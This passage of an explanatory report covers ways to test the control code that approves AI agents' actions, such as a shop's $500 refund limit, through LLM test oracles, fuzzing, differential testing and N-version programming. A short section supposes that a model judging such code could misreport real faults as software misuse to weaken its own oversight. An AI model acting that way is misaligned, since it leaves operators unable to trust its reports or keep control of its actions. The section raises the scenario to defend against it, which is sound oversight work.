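| LlamaIndex | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| LangChain | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| CrewAI | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Four existing test generators reported no bugs in the same frameworks. The researchers examined the 506 usable failures from those generators and found only one real bug, so a better oracle alone would not have helped the tools much.

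One of the LlamaIndex bugs was a silent failure. The code was supposed to avoid storing duplicate facts, but it stored each fact as one type of Python object and searched for it as another. The two never matched, so the code saved every duplicate. If the shop's check for an earlier refund on the same order had this fault, it would never find one.

Some of the 40 bugs affected data that permission checks depend on, though most were not in the checks themselves. Six were in code that handles configuration and data formats, where a field could silently disappear. Four were in code that reads the model's output, where a tool call could go missing or its arguments could change.

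To measure the oracle separately, two developers classified 1,000 failed tests by hand and found that 28 came from real bugs. On average, 91.17% of the AI oracle's bug reports were correct (its precision). The best passive method, a model that is given only the test and its error message, reached 29.27%, even though it used GPT-5.2 and LogicHunter's oracle used the smaller GPT-5-mini.

The oracle's high precision meant missing more bugs. In one typical run it found 20 of the 28 bugs and raised two false alarms. Without the requirement that four sessions agree, it found 24 bugs and raised 12 false alarms. Dropping the requirement seems better for a refund check, because dismissing ten extra false alarms does less harm than leaving four more bugs in place. On a separate set of 31 bugs that developers had already fixed, the oracle recognised only 61%, fewer than the passive methods did.

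These rates also apply only to tests that fail. If a framework wrongly allows an action and no probe checks for it, the test passes and LogicHunter discards it. The oracle doesn't count an unexpected error on undefined input as a bug. That is reasonable for a general framework, but in control code the same error might decide whether a payment goes through. Long and colleagues add that the method is less suited to bugs that depend on several functions together or on outside data, such as the contents of a database. The shop's approvals are outside data of this kind.

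### Using a model to judge code that oversees models

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, suggest asking what justifies a verdict. They reviewed 83 studies in which a language model wrote a test oracle or acted as one. In 42 of them, the verdict didn't depend on any specification. Some of these oracles relied on the model's own knowledge. Others took the existing code as correct, so they can detect later changes but not bugs that are already there. A model that saw only AWS's example rule could write a test requiring the code to refuse a $500 refund.

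Several sessions of one model may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges. If four sessions each had a 20% chance of wrongly dismissing a bug, and their errors were independent, all four would dismiss it only 0.16% of the time. If the errors all came from the same misreading of the documentation, that figure would be 20%. Similarly, a model that writes the permission code and then judges it may make the same mistake both times.

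Control code exists partly because the operator doesn't fully trust the model. A model trying to weaken its own oversight could dismiss a real fault in that code as a misuse of the software. LogicHunter's precision and recall were measured with a model that makes honest mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work with a model that is trying to mislead.

A team can reduce this risk by having the model propose properties and ordinary code check whether they hold. In 65 of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, another mechanism likewise checked what the model produced. A person can also read the property about payments over $500 in a few seconds. The model could still propose weak properties or leave out an important one, so people should write the few most important ones themselves.

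People should also check some of the failures that the model dismisses. In the LogicHunter run with two false alarms, the oracle dismissed 978 failures, eight of which were real bugs. A person who reviewed 100 of the 978 at random would have had about a 58% chance of finding at least one of those bugs.

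## What do coverage-guided and grammar-based fuzzing find?

An oracle can only check the cases a test runs. To find a rare fault in the shop's refund code, a fuzzer has to produce a request that reaches the faulty line, and random data seldom does. Modern fuzzers make this more likely by tracking which code each input runs, building inputs from a grammar, or doing both.

### From line noise to coverage feedback

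*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes the experiment that gave fuzzing its name. One of the researchers was working over a telephone line during a storm, and noise on the line added stray characters to his commands. Several programs crashed when they should have given an error message. The researchers then wrote fuzz, a program that produces random characters, and fed its output to 88 utilities on seven versions of Unix. Depending on the version, 24–33% of the utilities crashed or hung.

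Many of the crashed programs had written past the end of an array. Others had ignored error codes returned by functions, and one of these looped forever when its input ended in the middle of a line. A refund check that ignored an error from the approval service would have the same bug. Miller and colleagues counted every run that ended normally as a success, whatever the program had printed. Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the study in 1995 in *Fuzz Revisited* and found that reliability had noticeably improved, but failures were still common.

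The original fuzz learned nothing from one input that could help it choose the next. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a later fuzzer, adds code to the program under test that records which branches each input takes. Slightly simplified, American Fuzzy Lop's *The afl-fuzz approach* gives this procedure:

1. Put some sample inputs, called seeds, in a queue.
2. Take an input from the queue and trim it as far as possible without changing how the program behaves.
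3. Make many altered copies, for example by flipping bits or changing numbers.
4. Run the program on each copy, and save any copy that makes it crash.
5. If a copy causes a jump between two pieces of code that no earlier input caused, add it to the queue.
6. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the seed is a $740 refund without an approval, which the shop's code holds. AFL deletes the 7 in one copy, so the amount becomes $40 and the code pays it immediately. No earlier input has run that branch, so AFL keeps the copy and alters it further. Over time the queue fills with requests that take different routes through the code. When a request causes a failure, a tool can shrink it by removing parts and rerunning the program to check that the failure remains.

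Coverage feedback doesn't guide AFL toward the boundary of the $500 refund limit. Requests for $400 and $740 together take both branches of the comparison, so a request for exactly $500 runs no new code.

AFL typically runs a whole program. Developers link LLVM's libFuzzer with a library, and it calls a single function in that library, the fuzz target. The shop's fuzz target could pass the generated data to the parser and the refund check, with stubs in place of the monitor and the payment service. libFuzzer's original developers have moved on to another fuzzer, Centipede, but libFuzzer still gets important fixes.

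In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that after five months the service was running 10 trillion inputs a day on 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, it had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

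### Why random bytes stop at the parser

The shop's assistant might propose the $740 refund in this form:

`{"tool":"refund","order":1182,"amount":740.00}`

The first 16 characters name the tool. A byte has 256 possible values, so the chance that 16 random bytes match those characters is 1 in 256¹⁶, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. At 10 trillion inputs a day, a match would take around 10²³ years on average. Allowing for extra spaces or a different order of fields hardly changes this.

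Starting from a valid request helps only a limited amount. Only about 1% of the possible one-byte replacements in this request leave a refund that the shop can still read, usually because they change one digit to another. Most of the others break the format or misspell a name, and the parser rejects them, so the fuzzer spends most of its time testing the parser's error handling.

A grammar avoids this. It is a set of rules, each of which replaces a symbol with text, other symbols or a mixture. A generator starts with one symbol and applies rules until only text is left. The grammar below produces a refund request and the approval, if any, that the test should put in the shop's records beforehand:

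```
CASE     → REQUEST APPROVAL                                  (1)
REQUEST  → {"tool":"refund","order":ORDER,"amount":AMOUNT}   (2)
APPROVAL → none                                              (3)
APPROVAL → {"order":ORDER,"amount":AMOUNT}                   (4)
ORDER    → 1182                                              (5)
ORDER    → 1183                                              (6)
AMOUNT   → 400.00                                            (7)
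AMOUNT   → 500.00                                            (8)
AMOUNT   → 500.01                                            (9)
AMOUNT   → 740.00                                            (10)
```

Applying rules 1, 2, 5, 8 and 3 gives a refund of exactly $500 with no approval:

```
CASE ⇒ REQUEST APPROVAL
     ⇒ {"tool":"refund","order":ORDER,"amount":AMOUNT} APPROVAL
     ⇒ {"tool":"refund","order":1182,"amount":AMOUNT} APPROVAL
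     ⇒ {"tool":"refund","order":1182,"amount":500.00} APPROVAL
     ⇒ {"tool":"refund","order":1182,"amount":500.00} none
```

Applying rules 1, 2, 5, 10, 4, 5 and 9 gives a different case:

```
CASE ⇒ REQUEST APPROVAL
     ⇒ {"tool":"refund","order":ORDER,"amount":AMOUNT} APPROVAL
     ⇒ {"tool":"refund","order":1182,"amount":AMOUNT} APPROVAL
     ⇒ {"tool":"refund","order":1182,"amount":740.00} APPROVAL
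     ⇒ {"tool":"refund","order":1182,"amount":740.00} {"order":1182,"amount":AMOUNT}
     ⇒ {"tool":"refund","order":1182,"amount":740.00} {"order":1182,"amount":500.01}
```

Both requests pass the parser and reach the decision logic. The $500 request tests the boundary of the limit, and the shop should pay it. The $740 request reaches the check that compares the refund with the approval. The shop should hold it because the approval is for $500.01, but code that compared only the order numbers would wrongly pay it.

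This grammar produces 72 cases, so a program could try them all. A realistic grammar produces far more, so the generator has to sample. If it chooses between rules 3 and 4 with equal probability, half of its tests will have no approval, although only a ninth of the 72 cases lack one.

Grammars like this one are context-free, so the generator expands each symbol independently. In a larger grammar, an approval would therefore rarely match its refund. *NAUTILUS* (Aschermann, Jauernig and colleagues, 2019) deals with a similar problem in XML, a text format in which each opening tag needs a closing tag of the same name. The paper's fuzzer, Nautilus, lets a rule run a small script, which can generate the name once and use it in both places. The shop could do the same with the order number and the amount.

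### How much deeper a grammar reaches

In *Grammar-based Whitebox Fuzzing* (2008), Godefroid, Kieżun and Levin measured how much a grammar helps whitebox fuzzing. Whitebox fuzzing runs a program on an input and records the conditions the input met at each branch as a formula. It then reverses one condition and uses a solver to look for an input that satisfies the new formula. For a $740 refund, one condition might be that the amount exceeds $500. Reversing it gives a refund of $500 or less, which should take the other branch.

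Whitebox fuzzing tends to get stuck in the early stages of programs that read structured text. For example, each pattern of spaces between words is a separate route through the lexer, the part that divides text into units called tokens. Godefroid and colleagues therefore wrote the conditions in terms of tokens instead of bytes, and made the solver accept only inputs that fit the grammar.

One example is an empty JavaScript function, `function f(){ }`. Suppose the fuzzer reverses the condition that the fourth token is a closing parenthesis. The grammar allows only a parameter name there instead, and the solver fills in the rest to give `function f(id){ }`. If no valid program fits the reversed condition, the fuzzer abandons that line of search. This happened with 29% of the formulas in the experiments.

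The test program was the JavaScript interpreter in Internet Explorer 7. Its code generator is the deepest of the three modules that the researchers measured, and an input has to get through the lexer and parser to reach it. Each automatic method ran for two hours:

| Method | Inputs | Share reaching the code generator | Coverage of the code generator | Coverage of the whole interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
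| Random changes to valid programs | 8,658 | 17.6% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Random programs from the grammar | 7,837 | 72.2% | 61.2% | 11.9% |
| Whitebox fuzzing | 6,883 | 16.5% | 53.5% | 14.7% |
| Whitebox fuzzing with tokens only | 3,086 | 15.5% | 53.0% | 16.4% |
| Whitebox fuzzing with the grammar | 2,378 | 80.7% | 81.5% | 20.0% |
| Developers' own tests | 2,820 | 100% | 91.6% | 58.8% |

Adding the grammar to whitebox fuzzing raised coverage of the code generator from about 53% to 81%, with a third as many inputs. The methods without a grammar barely improved on their 50 starting programs, which already covered 50.9% of that module. But the developers' tests, built up over several years, covered almost three times as much of the interpreter as the best automatic method, so a fuzzer is better used alongside good hand-written tests than in place of them.

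A grammar usually only approximates what a program accepts. The official JavaScript grammar allows a `break` statement anywhere in a function, but the parser accepts one only inside a loop or a switch. Longer random programs are more likely to contain such an error. The code generator was reached by 76% of programs with 10 tokens but only 1% of those with 100. Refund requests with many optional fields could also be rejected more often, so short requests are a sensible place to start.

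Nautilus combines a grammar with coverage feedback like AFL's. It generates 1,000 random inputs and keeps those that reach new code, along with each one's derivation tree, a record of which rule produced which part. It then alters the tree instead of the text. In the shop's grammar, it could replace one amount with another, or move an approval from one test into another, and the result would still be valid.

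Aschermann and colleagues compared it with AFL on interpreters for four programming languages. AFL started from 1,000 inputs generated from the same grammar. These are the average shares of branches covered after 24 hours, over 20 runs:

| Interpreter | Nautilus | Nautilus without feedback | AFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChakraCore (JavaScript) | 34.0% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| mruby (Ruby) | 53.7% | 37.7% | 28.0% |
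| PHP | 11.7% | 6.1% | 2.2% |
| Lua | 66.7% | 47.9% | 54.4% |

Coverage feedback more than doubled the amount of new code that Nautilus reached in each interpreter. On Lua, AFL did better than grammar-based fuzzing without feedback, so a team that already has a grammar still gains a lot from measuring coverage.

Nautilus also found 13 new bugs, three of them in PHP. PHP's developers didn't treat those three as security bugs, because only "obviously malicious" code would trigger them. That is reasonable for a language whose users normally write their own programs. Developers of control code can't dismiss such bugs, because their code has to handle input from an agent that may be acting against its operator.

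### Faults these methods find and miss

Fuzzers do best with faults that stop a program or exhaust its resources. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) collects 77 confirmed bugs that a fuzz target can trigger, from 43 open-source projects. Forty-five are memory errors, such as reading past the end of a buffer. The rest include nine excessive requests for memory, eight uncaught exceptions, five failed assertions and two cases of runaway recursion. The researchers picked the bugs by hand, so the counts don't show how common each kind is.

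Much control code is written in languages such as Python, where memory-safety errors are rare, so other bugs matter more. In a fail-open system, a refund check that throws an exception or runs out of memory lets the payment through.

Deep nesting is a typical cause of crashes, because a parser that calls itself once for each level of brackets can run out of stack space. The usual fix is to reject input nested beyond a maximum depth. People rarely write tests with thousands of levels, but Nautilus has a mutation that repeats a nested part up to 32,768 times.

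Errors in handling numbers can be harder to detect. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes one in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, which stored a count in a 16-bit field. That field holds values up to 65,535, and larger values wrap around, starting again from 0. If the shop stored amounts in cents this way, $740 would become $84.64 and pass the limit check. The fix is to use a larger field or reject values that don't fit.

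The shop's version of this fault doesn't cause a crash, so the fuzzer needs an oracle to detect it. The fuzz target can check the property about payments over $500 and stop the program if a payment violates it, which the fuzzer then records as a crash. Without such an oracle, even complete coverage of the refund check shows only that each line can run.

A grammar also excludes malformed input by design. The refund grammar always gives the amount once, as a number, but a real model may omit it, repeat it or write it as text. Keeping to valid input can also reduce coverage. In Godefroid and colleagues' tests, whitebox fuzzing with tokens covered 35.4% of the lexer without the grammar and 24.8% with it. Nautilus partly makes up for this by applying some of AFL's random changes, which can break the grammar's rules. The shop could also fuzz its parser separately with altered bytes, or add grammar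 rules that produce common mistakes.

### AI-written fuzz targets and inputs

Somebody has to write each fuzz target, and code that no target calls doesn't get fuzzed. In 2023 Google began using language models to write targets for OSS-Fuzz. By November 2024 those targets had covered over 370,000 more lines of code in 272 projects (The Hacker News, 2024). SC Media reported that they had found 26 bugs, or about one for every 14,000 newly covered lines.

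One of the 26 bugs was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and had probably been there for two decades. Google said the existing fuzz targets written by people could not have found it. Google also warned that bugs can survive in code that tests already run, because the same line may work in one state of the program and fail in another.

Existing fuzz targets can be faulty too. FuzzingBrain, a project that uses language models to find bugs, spent part of 2026 auditing the targets in OSS-Fuzz. Its paper *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists 62 reported vulnerabilities in 26 projects, most of them from these audits. Repairing broken targets exposed two old bugs, one of which had been in OpenSSL for 25 years. The shop's team should confirm that its fuzz target reaches the refund check before drawing conclusions from a run without failures.

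Models can also write the inputs themselves. Sheng and colleagues gave three of Anthropic's models the source code and a fuzz target for each of the 77 bugs, but no description of the bug. The models had up to 30 minutes per task to read the code and write inputs that would crash it.

| Model | Tasks with at least one crash | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60 of 77 | $2.51 | 8 minutes |
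| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 of 77 | $3.29 | 17 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 of 77 | $0.56 | 4 minutes |

These are low prices for a reproducible crash. But every task contained a confirmed bug, so a team should expect a lower success rate on its own code. In 13 of the tasks, no model crashed the program. The benchmark compares the models only with one another, so it is unclear how a conventional fuzzer would have done for the same money.

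### Searching for variants of known bugs

Wrong decisions in control code are logic bugs, which conventional fuzzers often miss. Park and Yun built AFuzz to try to find such bugs in V8. Its seeds are reports of past bugs instead of sample inputs. An AI agent works out the cause of an old bug and looks for other places in the code that might contain the same mistake. It then writes and runs a test for each suspected bug. The suspected bug counts only if the test produces evidence, such as a crash, a failed internal check or a result that contradicts the JavaScript specification. A final agent reruns the test and decides whether to accept the bug.

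AFuzz found the overflow in V8 by starting from an earlier bug in one of V8's compilers, which also stored a count in 16 bits. The new bug was the same mistake in a different compiler, where triggering it took a WebAssembly program instead of JavaScript. Random changes to the original test would almost certainly never have produced that program.

AFuzz ran for about a month on about 750 past bugs and found 40 bugs, three of which other people had already reported. Developers had fixed 28 by the time of the paper, and four earned bounties totalling $35,000. Google fuzzes V8 constantly, so these are probably bugs that conventional fuzzing rarely finds. As a check, Park and Yun ran Fuzzilli, a specialised JavaScript fuzzer, for 72 hours, and found no bugs.

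Smaller experiments compared the full version, which uses four agents in sequence, with a single agent that did all the work. With 100 seeds each, the full version found nine bugs for $2,846 (about $316 per bug) and the single agent found eight for $1,189 (about $149 per bug). Each version also raised one false alarm.

Results vary a lot from run to run. Park and Yun took 21 bugs that AFuzz had found and reran the search for each one five times. The full version of AFuzz found 15 of them again in at least one run, but only 32 of the 105 runs succeeded. A single run that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the code is sound.

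Using past bugs to find new ones could suit approval checks, because different agents' checks do similar jobs and may share mistakes. Starting from past V8 bugs, AFuzz found five bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine and 14 in Safari's, one of which was already known. Similarly, a fault in one coding agent's approval check could guide a search for faults in another's. A new refund system has no bug history of its own, and AFuzz did worse without past bugs. On budgets of about $1,000, it found two bugs in three runs without them and nine in three runs with them.

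Cost is the main obstacle to running such a system continuously. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) argues that continuous scanning by AI agents is too expensive for most projects and often produces many false alarms. Kilian and Ingram work for Google, which runs OSS-Fuzz, so they may have an interest in that conclusion, but Park and Yun also ran out of money after about a quarter of their seeds. AFuzz produced few false alarms, which suggests that requiring a working test solves much of that problem.

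Google now combines the two approaches. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory error in a C or C++ project, an AI agent called CodeMender looks for the cause, writes and tests a repair, and a Google engineer reviews the result. The shop could combine them differently, using a conventional fuzzer to check its payment property after every change and an agent to search for variants whenever somebody finds a new kind of mistake.

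## What does comparing two implementations find?

A grammar can produce thousands of valid refund requests, but somebody still has to work out which ones the shop should pay. A second program that follows the same rules can do this automatically. For the shop, it needs only a few lines:

```
def should_pay(order, amount, approvals):
    if amount <= 500:
        return True
    return (order, amount) in approvals
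```

The shop's real refund code does much more, such as parsing requests, looking up approvals in a database and writing to a log. But both programs should give the same answer in each of the 72 cases that the refund grammar produces. If the real code wrongly required an approval for a refund of exactly $500, the two would disagree in 16 cases. If the real code checked only the order number in an approval, they would disagree in 12.

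*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) described this method after several years of testing compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. A compiler translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The tester looks for inputs that make the systems produce different results, or that make one of them crash or run forever. Few inputs lead to a difference in software that already works fairly well, but a computer can try millions.

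### Interpreting a disagreement

If the specification allows only one answer and two systems disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so two correct compilers can give different results. Two correct refund systems might also word a refusal differently. The shop should ignore the wording and compare whether each system moves money, and how much.

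McKeeman's system also shrank each test that showed a possible bug before a person looked at it. This typically cut programs of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, though it could take 10,000 compilations or more.

Settings are inputs too, so the shop should vary its refund limit and its gateway's mode along with the requests. The first test McKeeman's team ran with randomly generated compiler options showed that one compiler couldn't compile its own header files.

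Most of the bugs were in the compilers that DIGITAL used for comparison, but a significant number were in its own. DIGITAL's developers didn't always welcome these findings. Some objected that nobody would write such programs, and a team that already has a long list of known bugs has little use for a tool that finds more. McKeeman recommends the method for software that has few known errors and needs to be correct. An approval check should fit that description.

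The two systems can also be an old program and its replacement, as when Amazon replaced an authorisation engine with a verified one.

### Csmith and C compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) showed that this method can find many bugs in mature software. The paper's tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. A script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the resulting executables and compares the number each executable prints at the end. With three or more compilers, the researchers could use a majority vote to guess which one was wrong.

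The hard part is generating programs that have only one correct result. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, which make a program meaningless, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the standard allows compilers to differ. Csmith avoids these by analysing each program while generating it and by adding checks, such as one that keeps an array index within range.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 new bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The developers of GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, classified 25 of the bugs as highest priority. A version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true. The shop's $500 limit depends on the same kind of comparison.

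Adding the random programs to the compilers' existing tests didn't significantly increase code coverage, yet they exposed bugs that those tests had missed.

CompCert, a compiler that its developers had largely proved correct, did best. Csmith found six mistranslations in CompCert's unproved parts. Csmith found none in the version under development in early 2011, although Yang and colleagues had spent about six processor-years testing the compiler.

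### How Cedar's developers test it

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore uses Cedar to decide whether to allow agents' tool calls, so a bug in Cedar's engine could let through a refund that a shop's correctly written rules forbid. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developers wrote the core of the engine twice.

One version is a short model in Lean, a programming language in which developers can prove statements about their programs. The other is the production code, written in Rust, which includes optimisations and helpful error messages. The core consists of an evaluator, which works out whether a rule applies to a request, an authoriser, which combines the results into "allow" or "deny", and a validator, which checks rules for mistakes before anyone uses them. The evaluator and authoriser take 897 lines in Lean and 4,877 in Rust, and the validator takes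 532 lines in Lean and 6,702 in Rust.

The developers prove properties of the model, for example that the authoriser denies any request that no rule permits. They then use differential testing to check that the Rust code behaves like the model. A fuzzer runs each test for six hours a day, producing millions of inputs for most tests. The model is fast enough for this, taking a median of 6 microseconds per decision, compared with 10 for the Rust code. According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* (2024), the team doesn't release a new version unless the model, proofs and differential tests are up to date.

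The team also saves a reduced set of the fuzzer's inputs and runs them as ordinary tests during development. These tests caught several bugs in new features before the code reached the daily run.

### Generating rules and requests together

A randomly generated rule rarely fits a randomly generated request. The rule might refer to an order that doesn't exist, or compare a customer's name with a number. Both implementations would then report an error, and the test would reveal little about how they make decisions.

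Cedar's developers therefore start from a schema, which describes the types of user, action and resource and the information that each one has. Applied to the shop, the method has four steps:

1. Generate a schema, in which an order might have a customer and a price.
2. Generate records that fit the schema, such as order 1182 with a price of $740.
3. Generate a rule that uses those fields, such as a limit on the price.
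4. Generate a request about one of the records, such as a refund on order 1182.

Because this generator produces mostly valid conditions, it rarely tests how Cedar handles errors. The team wrote a second generator that uses real records and fields but can combine them wrongly, for example by comparing a name with a number. They hoped coverage feedback would also steer it toward valid conditions, so they could drop the first generator. But the first, schema-based generator still reached more of the core logic and found bugs faster, so they kept both.

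The tests were still weaker than their coverage suggested, because many inputs exercised only error handling even when the tests ran every line. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from the schema-based generator were the constant "true" or "false", which left nothing to evaluate. The team added a generator that builds expressions of many types, including text, not only conditions. Only 9.7% of its true-or-false expressions are bare constants. Many of the others compare pieces of text, which exercises the error-prone code that handles special characters.

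### What Cedar's tests found

Disselkoen and colleagues list 21 bugs that the tests found. Ten came from comparing the model with the Rust code, and the other 11 came from properties that the Rust code should satisfy by itself:

| Test | What should hold | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Authoriser parity | The model and the Rust code make the same decision | 6 |
| Validator parity | The model and the Rust code accept the same rules | 4 |
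| Parser round trip | Printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule | 6 |
| Formatter round trip | Tidying a rule's layout doesn't change the rule | 2 |
| Validation soundness | A rule that the validator accepts never causes a type error | 3 |
| Random bytes | The parser handles arbitrary input safely | 0 |

Most of the differences in the authoriser test were in small supporting functions. Four of the six concerned internet addresses, and one led the team to replace an outside library with its own code. In another, the error was in the model, which rejected a valid way to write an address. A separate test of how the authoriser combines several rules found no bugs. The shop might see a similar pattern, since its limit check is a single comparison but the code that reads amounts and currencies is much longer.

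A disagreement can also show that the specification is unclear. An early version of Cedar had a function that returned the length of a piece of text, and its two implementations counted in different units. The team decided that the function would confuse users and removed it.

Writing the proofs exposed four more bugs, all in the validator. One of them made it run forever on certain inputs.

### What Cedar's tests missed

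The paper also lists nine bugs that the tests missed, all of which the team has fixed. They fall into three groups:

| Why the tests missed them | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The generators didn't produce an input that would trigger the bug | The Rust evaluator handled group membership wrongly; it accepted an invalid decimal number; the validator ran forever on some inputs |
| The tests didn't systematically include malformed rules or schemas | The parser crashed on some malformed rules; it accepted others; the schema parser accepted unknown attributes |
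| No test called the relevant function | Linking a rule to a template could crash; conversion of some valid rules to JSON, a common data format, could fail; the validator checked rules made from templates incorrectly |

The error in group membership is probably the most worrying, because many permissions depend on a user's group. The team had a model to compare with, but none of the test inputs revealed the difference.

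Neither valid rules nor random bytes were likely to trigger the parser crash. Most of the tests built only valid rules, and random bytes seldom come close to forming a rule. The team was looking into tests that produce almost valid rules by making small changes to the grammar.

It is unclear whether the team has since closed these gaps. A 2025 version of Cedar's security documentation and a 2026 article on Lean's website both describe essentially the same process as in 2024.

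According to its documentation, Cedar is responsible for evaluating rules correctly, and its users are responsible for writing the right rules. The comparison, like the XACML oracle XACMET, assumes the rules are right, so it can't find mistakes in them.

Both versions also follow Cedar's policy of ignoring a rule that causes an error. This is safe for a rule that permits something, because Cedar denies requests by default, but a rule that forbids something would no longer have any effect. The remedy is to run the validator on every rule, since a rule that passes won't cause a type error on data that fits the schema. Comparing the two versions can't show whether ignoring rules that cause errors is a good design, because both do it.

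### Running several XACML engines

XACML, the standard language for access rules, has had several decision engines, so testers can compare the engines' decisions instead of writing a model. Li, Hwang and Xie published this method in 2008 as part of the project *Testing and Verification of Security Policies*, which also released a tool for it. Bertolino and colleagues checked XACMET against a majority vote among engines, and consider the method effective but resource-intensive.

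An XACML engine can return "permit", "deny", "not applicable" or, when there is an error, "indeterminate". A tester who compared only whether the engines permitted access would miss one that returned "deny" when it should have returned "indeterminate".

A majority of engines can still be wrong. If two engines permit a $740 refund and one denies it, the one that denies it may be the only one that applied the rule correctly. During testing, a person can check the standard to see which is right. A live system has to act immediately, and it is safer to refuse whenever the engines disagree. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes a decision point that does this with two engines.

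Sometimes there is no second implementation available to compare. *Conformance Testing of Balana* (2016) tested Balana against the XACML 3.0 standard because it was then the only open-source engine for that version.

### When both versions are wrong

Suppose one developer misreads the shop's limit as "less than $500" and writes both the refund code and `should_pay`. The two programs will agree in all 72 cases, but the shop will refuse valid refunds. A fault that two implementations share, so that they agree on the wrong answer, is called a common-mode fault.

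Having different people write the two programs seems an obvious solution. By the 1980s, engineers were relying on this in safety-critical systems. Swedish State Railways, for example, ran two programs to control signals in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if the results differed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other and treating agreement as a sign that both were correct.

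These uses depend on the versions rarely failing on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California worked separately to write programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests.

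Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs.

If the programs failed independently, it would be possible to predict how often two or more would fail together. Let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. The probability that none of the 27 fails on a given input is

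P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The probability that at least two fail is therefore 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this comes to about 130 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, almost ten times as many:

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
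|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The failures of some pairs of programs overlapped almost completely. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, they would probably not have coincided at all.

Comparing those two programs might still have exposed some of the failures, because each returned 241 true-or-false results and the two could fail on the same input in different ways. But if an approval check can only answer "allow" or "deny", two engines that are both wrong about an input always agree, so comparing them would miss the error.

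About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form. They do if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding led to wrong answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification.

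Before the experiment, the researchers suspected that people working separately would make the same mistakes at boundaries. A refund of exactly $500 is a boundary case, so having different people write the two implementations may not be enough to protect the shop from a mistake there.

### The dispute over the experiment

The sharpest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them nearly five years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

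The critics argued that the students had worked without a proper development process, that 200 tests were too few and that the problem was too small. They also cited a UCLA study of six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical. They believed a more rigorous process would have prevented most of the shared faults.

Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. In Kelly's experiment, for example, the average failure rate was 27%, though they acknowledged that its inputs may have been unusually difficult. They also objected to counting identical faults, because two quite different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study hadn't tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed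 many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

The best evidence for their view is a later NASA-led study, which ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also found that failures were not independent. The NASA programmers followed a method close to UCLA's, and Kelly was one of the researchers, so a careless process or a hostile team is unlikely to explain the result.

A second version can still be useful. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, an average single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority of three programs failed on about 40. Given the measured failure rates, the majority would have failed on only about one input in a million if failures had been independent.

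Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separate implementations fail independently when the software must almost never fail.

### Choosing a second implementation

The results from Csmith are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest this is because most of the bugs were in parts that work on a compiler's internal version of the program, which differs greatly between compilers. Unlike Knight and Leveson, they had no separate reference program, so they couldn't detect an error that every compiler shared. But an error shared by only some of the compilers would have shown up, so the lack of such cases is fairly good evidence that unrelated compilers rarely share errors.

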